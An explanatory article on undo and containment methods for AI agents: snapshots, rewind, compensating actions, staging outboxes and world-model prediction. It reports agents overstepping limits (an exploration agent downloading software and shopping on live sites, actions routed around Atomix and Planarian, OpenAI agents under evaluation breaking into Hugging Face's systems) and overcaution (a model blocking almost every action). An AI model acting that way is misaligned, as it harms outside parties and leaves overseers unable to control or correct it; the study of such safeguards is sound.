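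Fast snapshots also make it practical to undo small side effects. Running a project's tests leaves temporary files that can affect later steps. DeltaBox can save a snapshot before the tests and restore it afterwards, keeping only the test results.

Templates take up memory because each one keeps its own copy of whatever has changed since it was made. In one test, memory use grew 4.7 times within 28 snapshots. DeltaBox can limit this by discarding snapshots that the search can no longer return to. It can also skip snapshots after commands that only read files, and repeat those commands if the agent goes back to that point.

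DeltaBox needs a modified file-system module inside the operating system, which the owners of shared computers may not allow. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by running the agent's programs on a substitute for the operating system's core that needs no special privileges. It copies a whole running environment, including its internal network connections. It cut the time to copy a session of a chip-design program from 86.5 seconds to 1.03 seconds.

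*TenonAgent* (2026) describes a simpler method, which runs each action as a fresh process. Nothing in memory carries over between actions, so the system only has to save the files. This would not work for the online shop, whose server has to keep running. In such cases TenonAgent doesn't attempt recovery and leaves the sandbox running.

### Going back without forgetting the mistake

If a system restores the conversation along with the files, the agent loses what it learned from the failed attempt and may repeat it. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) keeps a written record of the failure.

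Each time the language model makes a decision, AgentRewind saves the conversation and the files in the agent's workspace. The agent can choose to rewind when it stops making progress. It picks an earlier point and writes a note about what it tried, what went wrong and what to do differently. If it returns to step k, it continues from

(cₖ + M, sₖ),

where cₖ is the saved conversation, sₖ is the saved workspace and M is the collection of notes from all its rewinds so far.

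The researchers built a test of 82 engineering tasks, each with five to 12 requirements. When the agent submitted its work, a program checked the requirements in order and described only the first one that failed. A run ended when the agent met every requirement or failed the same one five times in a row. The table shows the share of tasks completed by two OpenAI models, averaged over three runs.

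| Strategy after a failure | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Start again with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Continue, with a monitor that blocks actions it judges unsafe | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| Rewind with AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

The monitor had to assess each action before it ran, and with GPT-5.4 it nearly halved the success rate. With rollback, the agent can try a doubtful action and see the result. AgentRewind's advantage over starting again was less certain with the smaller model, where the difference in completed tasks was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

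One task shows why it helps to return to the middle of a run. GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a library for astronomical images and then catalogue a set of image files, six of which were deliberately malformed and had to stay unchanged. It repaired the library but ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six files. When it continued from there, the malformed files it created as replacements didn't match the originals. Restarting restored the original files but lost the repairs, and 26 restarts did not produce a complete solution. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to just before it ran the catalogue program, kept the repairs, used the correct setting and met all ten requirements.

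Zhuang and colleagues also removed one part of AgentRewind at a time, using GPT-5.4.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Conversation not restored | 65.9% |
| No notes on failed attempts | 51.2% |
| Files not restored | 43.9% |

The agent succeeded 62.2% of the time when it never rewound. Restoring the conversation without the files left it with a conversation that no longer matched its workspace, and it succeeded less often. Rewinding without notes also lowered the success rate, presumably because the agent repeated its mistakes.

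In another test, the researchers took 50 runs that had failed and let the agent try again from the same point. It completed 30% of them when it could rewind and 8% when it could only continue.

The agent still needs to find out that something has gone wrong. In these tests, the checking program reported which requirement had failed, and the researchers list this dependence on outside checks as a limitation. If an agent deletes a file that no requirement mentions, it may have no reason to rewind, and the deletion will remain in the finished work.

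### Curiosity on a computer desktop

The agents in these experiments explored to complete a task. *ScreenExplorer* (Niu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) instead trained an agent to explore a Linux desktop without a task. The agent saw screenshots and acted with the mouse and keyboard. Its training started from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that reads images and text.

A separate world model predicted the next screenshot and the text on it. The agent's reward for each action was

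r = f × (change + variety + surprise + intent).

The factor f is 1 if the agent writes its action in the correct format and 0 otherwise. Change measures how different the screen looks after the action. Variety compares all the screens before the action with all those after it. Surprise is 1 minus the similarity between the predicted and the actual screen. If a double-click opens a browser that the world model did not predict, the similarity might be 0.3 and the surprise 0.7. Once the world model learns to predict the browser, the similarity might be 0.95 and the surprise 0.05. The program calculates change, variety and surprise separately for images and text and adds the results. Intent rewards the agent for giving a reason that refers to what is on the screen.

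In each round, the agent took ten actions on each of eight desktops running in parallel. The world model learned from these 80 actions. The training method then compared the actions' rewards and made those with above-average rewards more likely. The desktops returned to their starting state before the next round. Two hundred rounds took about 26 hours on one graphics processor.

Niu and colleagues measured the diversity of the screens each agent visited in 20 episodes. A score of 0 would mean that every screen was the same. Training raised the small model's score from 0.21 to 0.51 and its share of correctly formatted actions from 62% to 99%. A fresh copy of the original model, trained on selected steps from the exploration, scored 0.53. A version of Qwen2.5-VL with 24 times as many parameters scored 0.43 without this training.

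Without the surprise reward, the agent stalled early in training, and a larger version with seven billion parameters also failed to improve. The researchers found that surprise made the rewards within a group of actions vary more, which gave the training method a clearer direction when the agent could still do very little.

Because surprise is a form of prediction error, the agent also ran into the noisy-television problem. News pages and video sites keep changing, and the agent got stuck clicking the first news item or opening videos. The world model's error stayed high throughout training. Niu and colleagues interpret this as sustained curiosity, but the error could also have stayed high because much of what the agent saw was unpredictable. They did not test ensemble disagreement, which might have distinguished between the two explanations.

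The reward also contains no penalty for damage, so deleting a folder could earn as much as opening one if it changed the screen as much. This is harmless on a desktop that resets after ten actions, but an agent that behaved the same way on someone's own computer could do a lot of damage. The agent also browsed live websites from inside the sandbox, and the larger version downloaded software and added a product to a shopping cart. Resetting the desktop could not undo anything those sites had recorded.

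### What a rollback guarantees

A rollback restores the saved local state. This guarantee is stronger in one respect than those of ActSafe and SPiDR, because it does not depend on predicting which actions are dangerous. If the agent deletes a folder that nobody expected it to touch, the rollback still restores that folder.

However, the guarantee covers only what the snapshot includes, and that differs between systems.

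| System | What returns | What stays as the agent left it |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | The project's files and the agent's processes | The core of the operating system, and files outside the project |
| AgentRewind | Most files in the workspace, and the conversation | Running programs, files that hold passwords, and the Git history if the workspace is itself a Git repository |
| Replit's rollback | The project's files, its settings and the conversation | The development database, unless the user selects it, and the production database |

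None of these systems can undo a request that the agent has already sent to an outside service.

Replit's default setting can produce the same kind of mismatch as the online shop's server. Suppose the agent renames a database column from `name` to `full_name` and updates the app's code to match. If the developer rolls back without selecting the database, the old code will look for a column that no longer exists. In its documentation, Replit advises users to consider the effect on their database and outside services before they roll back.

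The software that takes the snapshots also has to work correctly and stay out of the agent's reach. DeltaBox passed all 61 checks of its file system, which is good evidence that it works correctly but not proof. If an agent can delete the snapshots along with the files, its mistakes could become permanent.

### Real software without real users

A restorable copy of a computer system has a much smaller reality gap than a physics simulator. The actual database program runs the agent's commands in the copy, so a faulty command fails for the same reason it would fail in production.

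The data can still differ, since a development database may contain a few test accounts and sample records while the live one contains years of customer data. Suppose an agent adds a rule that no two customers may have the same email address. The rule works on 20 invented customers but fails on the live database because two real customers share an address. Replit's documentation warns about this case and others, such as converting a column to a new type when some existing values do not fit.

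Developers can reduce this difference by testing on a copy of the live data. Replit offers a temporary copy of the production environment, where developers can test an update on real records before publishing it. The agent's mistakes stay in the copy, but developers still have to protect the privacy of the customers whose records they use.

Even an exact copy of the data has no customers using it. Nobody places an order while the agent is changing the orders table, and thousands of people do not open the same page at once. An update can therefore pass every test in the copy and still fail in the live system.

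A rollback also does more harm when a system has users. In a sandbox, the agent made all the changes since the last snapshot, so nobody minds losing them. If an agent damages a shop's live database at three o'clock and the owner restores the two o'clock version, the damage disappears, but so does every order customers placed in between.

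## Actions that reach outside the sandbox

Suppose the agent that runs the online shop emails a customer the wrong price, pays a supplier, types a password into a stranger's web form and changes a delivery date in a courier's records. The owner then uses a system such as DeltaBox to restore the project's files and the agent's programs from an earlier snapshot. But the customer still has the email, the supplier still has the money, the stranger still knows the password, and the courier still has the new date.

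*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remember their past work, notes that effects outside the sandbox often have "no literal undo", because the agent does not own the systems where they took place. Restoring the local machine can make matters worse, because the agent may repeat a payment to a supplier if the restored records no longer show it. Of the 435 works the survey coded, only 27 offered any rollback mechanism.

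### Reversing an effect or holding it back

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) classifies outside effects by whether a later action can reverse them and whether a system can delay them. In its example, an agent booking a holiday reserves a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. If the flight booking fails, the agent can cancel the hotel, perhaps for a fee. It cannot recall the email, but a system can hold the email until all the reservations have succeeded.

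| Effect | Can a later action reverse it? | Can a system hold it back? |
|---|---|---|
| A changed record in a remote database | Yes, by writing the old value back | Yes, if the agent can continue without the database's answer |
| A hotel reservation | Yes, sometimes for a fee | Only if the agent can continue without the hotel's confirmation |
| A confirmation email | No | Yes |
| A secret in a question to an outside service, when the agent needs the answer to continue | No | No; the system can only refuse the question or let it through |

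The system also cannot hold back an email or payment after releasing it. An action's row can depend on the small print. For example, the same "Book" button may buy a refundable ticket at one fare and a non-refundable one at another.

### How Planarian undoes remote changes

A compensating action reverses the effect of an earlier operation on a service that offers no rollback. Database researchers proposed the technique in 1987 for long sequences of transactions. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines compensating actions with local snapshots.

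The Planarian system saves statepoints, which are restorable snapshots of the agent's whole environment at one moment. Each statepoint includes the files and programs in the agent's sandbox and the remote records the agent has changed. It also includes a description of that moment and notes on what happened when the agent continued from there.

The agent's requests to a remote service pass through a program called a proxy, which prepares each one for reversal.

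1. It checks whether it can make the request reversible, and refuses the request if it can't.
2. It saves the database rows that the request will change or delete.
3. It carries out the request.
4. It records which rows the request affected, including any new ones.
5. It adds a compensating action to a log.

The database treats steps 2 to 4 as a single transaction, so either all of them take effect or none do. The proxy therefore can't change a row without saving the old version.

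Suppose the shop's price list contains a mug at $20 and a bowl at $15, and the agent makes four changes.

| Request | What the proxy saves | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the mug from $20 to $25 | The row "mug, $20" | Write "mug, $20" back |
| Raise the mug from $25 to $30 | The row "mug, $25" | Write "mug, $25" back |
| Delete the bowl | The row "bowl, $15" | Put the row back |
| Add a plate at $12 | The identifier of the new row | Delete that row |

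The proxy undoes the four changes in reverse order. It deletes the plate, puts the bowl back, and sets the mug's price to $25 and then to $20. If it undid the changes in the order they were made, the mug would go to $20 first and end up at $25.

### Snapshot, rollback and fork

The agent, its user or the program that controls the agent can ask Planarian for three operations.

A snapshot creates a statepoint. Planarian waits for running commands and requests to finish, blocks new ones and freezes the sandbox. It saves the files and the programs' memory, then records the current position in the log of remote requests. It doesn't copy the remote database, because the log holds what is needed to return to this point.

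A rollback stops the sandbox, runs the compensating actions for every request since the statepoint, and restores the files and programs, so the sandbox stays consistent with the systems outside it. Guo and colleagues give the example of an agent that cleans up remote records and writes a local report of its changes. If a system restored only the local files, the report would disappear but the changes would remain. Like AgentRewind, Planarian gives the agent notes on its earlier attempts, but it doesn't rewind the conversation.

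A fork starts a second sandbox from a statepoint, so the agent can try two approaches at once. Some databases, such as Neon and Dolt, can create a separate data branch for each sandbox. If a service supports only compensating actions, Planarian stops the forked sandbox from using it, because both sandboxes would otherwise change the same records.

### Scores and overhead

Guo and colleagues tested rollback on three video games. When a game ended, such as when the character died, a language model reviewed the saved statepoints and chose whether to return to one or start again. Within 100 steps, the agent scored 15 times as much in Mario as an agent without Planarian, and 1.4 times as much in both Flappy Bird and a simplified version of Minecraft.

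Rollback accounted for only part of the gain. Taking a snapshot can shift a game's timing, and an agent also beat the one without Planarian when Planarian saved its game but never restored it. The full system did better still. The games did not test compensating actions on a remote service.

In a separate test of 50 database tasks, Planarian took a snapshot after every request and later rolled back both the sandbox and the database, which added 3% to the completion time. It added 1% on system-administration tasks and less than 3% on software-building tasks, compared with 20% and 59% for a system that saved everything in full each time. Like DeltaBox, Planarian can save snapshots while the agent waits for the language model.

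### When somebody else has used the record

Planarian refuses requests whose effects it can't undo. The prototype can compensate only for commands in SQL, the standard language for databases. To let an agent use a calendar or a booking site, developers would have to write compensating actions for that service, and no such action exists for a sent email.

The consistency guarantee also assumes that nobody else affects the records the agent reads and changes, but in a working shop, customers and employees do. Suppose the agent raises the mug to $25, a customer buys one at that price, and an employee then corrects the price to $22. A rollback that writes back "mug, $20" erases the employee's correction. It also leaves the customer's $25 charge in place, because the agent did not make that charge and the log has no compensating action for it.

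Atomix handles part of this problem. It can make one agent wait until another has finished with a record, and make an agent start again if a record it relied on has changed. In 100 simulated runs, four agents tried to cancel or alter the same order. They made about five conflicting changes per run without coordination and none with Atomix. But Atomix can't make the shop's employees or customers wait. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can see a reversible change before the system decides whether to keep it.

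Compensating actions can also fail. Mohammadi and colleagues gave each tool call in a set of customer-service tasks a 30% chance of failing. A task counted as a clean success only if it left no duplicate or half-finished changes. Atomix had clean successes in 57% of tasks, while a method that relied only on compensating actions had them in at most 7%.

### Holding effects back until the end

Staging means delaying an action's outside effects until a program or a person approves them. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies staging to a whole task at once.

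1. Cordon applies the agent's file changes to a private copy. The agent can read its own changes there, but nobody else can.
2. It puts outgoing messages and requests in an outbox instead of sending them.
3. It records which results the agent used to produce each later file or message.
4. When the task is ready, it checks all the changes and messages together against the user's request, the agent's permissions and the operator's rules.
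5. If they pass, it applies the file changes and releases the messages. If they fail, it discards both.

Checking an agent's steps together can reveal problems that no single step shows. In one example, an agent investigates a system failure by reading logs that contain a secret access key, then summarises the logs and prepares a message to its colleagues. Each step looks reasonable, and the message may not repeat the key exactly, but Cordon's records show that the message came from logs containing a secret.

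Chen and colleagues tested 45 risky workflows, all of which caused a forbidden effect when nothing intervened. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14 of them in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers built the workflows around the kinds of risk Cordon is designed to catch, so the result shows that it works on those risks but not how often it would miss others.

The Atomix study directly compared staging with compensating actions. Its agents tried to send 500 emails that should not have gone out, for example because a later step of the task failed.

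| Method | Invalid emails that got out, of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensating actions | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and trying again | 200 |
| Atomix, holding emails until the task is settled | 0 |
| Atomix, with emails wrongly labelled | 300 |

Atomix also delivered all 500 legitimate emails. The last row shows how much staging depends on its labels. Someone has to label an email as irreversible, and if the label is wrong, the system doesn't hold the email.

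Staging also stops working once an effect is released. Chen and colleagues treat a released effect as something to record and perhaps compensate for, because the system can no longer take it back. If a task ends with two emails, the first may go out before the second fails. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that no such system can prevent this unless the outside services cooperate.

Staging protects outsiders, but it also prevents an agent that explores in order to learn from observing the results of its actions. When Atomix holds an email, the agent receives only a notice that the email is queued and learns nothing about how the recipient would respond. With a hotel reservation, Atomix acts first and can compensate later by cancelling. The agent sees the hotel's real answer, but the reservation affects the hotel even if Atomix later cancels it.

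### Imagining a click before making it

Most websites don't give an agent a copy it can restore or a reliable way to undo a click. On a site such as Amazon, a click can place an order, create an account or change a privacy setting. In two studies from late 2024, a language model therefore predicted what each possible click would do before the agent clicked.

*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced WebDreamer, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as a world model, on the theory that a model trained on much of the web has learned how websites behave. At each page, the agent follows five steps.

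1. It proposes several actions, such as clicking a link or typing in a search box.
2. It discards those that are clearly irrelevant.
3. It asks the language model to describe how the page would change after each remaining action.
4. It asks a language model to score each imagined result as 1 if the task would be complete, 0.5 if it would be on track and 0 otherwise, and averages several such scores.
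5. It carries out the action with the highest average, looks at the real page and starts again.

In one example, an agent looking for a computer disk considers clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" or searching for "Disk". The imagined results of clicking "Electronics" score highest, at 0.8, so the agent clicks it.

In *Web Agents with World Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024) built an agent that works in a similar way, but they trained its world model themselves. They collected about 14,000 examples of actions and their results on simulated websites. Most of a page stays the same after a click, so they trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to describe only what changes, such as a new price. A second model estimates how far each predicted result advances the task.

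### Results against reactive agents and tree search

Both studies compared their agents with reactive agents, which choose an action without predicting its result, and with tree search, which tried out actions with real clicks. To return to an earlier page, tree search had to reset the website and repeat the earlier clicks, so Gu and colleagues could run it only on copies of websites.

| Test | Reactive agent | Agent that predicts results | Tree search |
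|---|---|---|---|
| WebDreamer, copies of three websites | 17.6% | 23.6% | 26.2% |
| WebDreamer, 100 tasks on live websites | 26.0% | 37.0% | Not feasible |
| WebDreamer, 104 other tasks on live websites | 20.2% | 25.0% | Not feasible |
| Chae and colleagues' agent, simulated copies of websites | 13.1% | 16.6% | 19.2% |

Prediction succeeded less often than tree search but needed fewer real clicks. On the copied shopping site, tree search averaged 11.4 actions and 786 seconds per task, while WebDreamer averaged 4.5 actions, the same as the reactive agent, and 179 seconds. Chae and colleagues likewise found their agent 5.3 times as fast as tree search.

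These figures measure task completion, not harm. An agent that bought the wrong item would fail the task, just as it would if it got lost in a menu. *SafePred* (2026) likewise criticizes this line of work for focusing on task performance rather than safety.

WebDreamer's scoring has the same gap. The language model scores an imagined result on whether it completes the task or makes progress towards it, and its instructions do not include checking whether anyone could reverse the action. If the task is to buy a ticket, clicking "Buy" looks like success whether or not the ticket is refundable.

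Training a model to predict the effects of clicks can also require a large number of real clicks. Gu and colleagues trained a cheaper world model, Dreamer-7B, on 3.1 million interactions collected by a program that randomly clicked links, typed in text boxes and chose options on live web pages. The researchers filtered out potentially harmful data afterwards, but this could not undo actions the program had already taken.

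### How often the predictions are wrong

Before building their agent, Chae and colleagues tested four leading language models of 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Given a web page and an action, each model had to choose the resulting page from two similar options. The models were right 54.75% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Better predictions would have helped GPT-4o choose actions. It picked the correct action out of ten 53% of the time when it saw only the current page, and 73% of the time when it also saw the true result of each action.

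Trained world models made mistakes too. Chae and colleagues examined 50 faulty predictions from theirs. Of these, 42% included something that did not exist, such as a product the shop did not sell. Another 26% were wrong about how part of a page worked, and 24% were correct but too vague to be useful.

Small error rates add up over a task. In a test by Gu and colleagues, the scoring model used Dreamer-7B's predictions to rank the right action at least as high as every alternative on 83% of pages, but it did so on every page of a task in only 52% of tasks. WebDreamer worked best when it predicted a single step, because longer rollouts included clicks on things that weren't on its own predicted pages. After a few such steps, all the plans looked about equally good.

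Later systems try to improve the predictions or use them differently. *R-WoM* (2025) notes that irreversible actions make plain trial and error infeasible. According to *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026), R-WoM looks up outside knowledge to reduce invented or outdated predictions, and WebEvolver improves the world model and the agent together. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes agents that may carry out an action only if the world model predicts success. SafePred similarly screens actions for predicted harm.

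An agent with a good world model may not use it well. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) let agents decide when to simulate an action before taking it, and found that they failed to use the world model effectively for foresight.

A prediction can also be accurate and still mislead. In *Beyond Plausible Prediction* (Hu, Cristea and colleagues, 2026), people judged 86.1% of 3,000 predictions from ten models to be plausible, but a plausible prediction can omit the fact that matters. If an agent is about to install an update from an unverified source, for example, a world model may correctly predict that the update will install but omit where it came from. Hu and colleagues call such a prediction a false-safe future when it leads the agent to act even though the rules require it to ask or stop.

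One test asks a model to choose between carrying out an action, asking the user and blocking it. WebSynthesis-Qwen3-8B wrongly allowed only 0.08% of unsafe actions, or about two in 2,400, but only because it blocked almost everything. It recognised none of the cases where it should have asked. Training models to report the relevant evidence did not reliably fix this, and could improve the evidence they reported while making their decisions worse.

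### When the model imagines a way back

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a $300 flight but is not yet sure of the date. The agent can either ask about the date or book now and cancel later if necessary. Its world model predicts that the booking will appear on the account page with a "Cancel" button. This is true of most bookings on the site, but the prediction omits that this fare is non-refundable. Booking now looks faster and risk-free, so the agent clicks "Buy".

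The agent then looks at the real page, as WebDreamer does after every action, and discovers the mistake. If it had only opened the wrong menu, it could go back and choose another, but correcting its expectations doesn't return the $300. Restoring the agent's own computer wouldn't recover the money either, and if that erased the agent's record of the purchase, the agent might buy a second ticket. Chae and colleagues open their paper with an agent that repeatedly buys a non-refundable ticket.

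A model that is usually right can still cause steady losses. If one fare in 20 is non-refundable and the model always predicts a refund, an agent that books and cancels 100 flights will lose about five fares, or $1,500. Model exploitation could raise the losses further by steering the agent towards plans whose risks the model does not capture.

The same mistake can make the other protections fail if their labels come from the agent's prediction. If a purchase is wrongly labelled refundable, the system will let it through immediately and plan to reverse it later, as Atomix did with the wrongly labelled emails. Planarian's default is safer here because it refuses any request it has no compensating action for. An agent that can't tell whether a fare is refundable should ask the user, a choice WebSynthesis-Qwen3-8B never made correctly.

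### Actions that bypass the checks

Compensation, staging and prediction protect outsiders only from actions that pass through them. Mohammadi and colleagues state that Atomix covers only calls made through its own tool connections, and Planarian can reverse only requests its proxy has recorded. If an agent reaches an outside system by another route, no compensating action is recorded and the action is not held in an outbox.

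In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. The independent evaluator METR examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.
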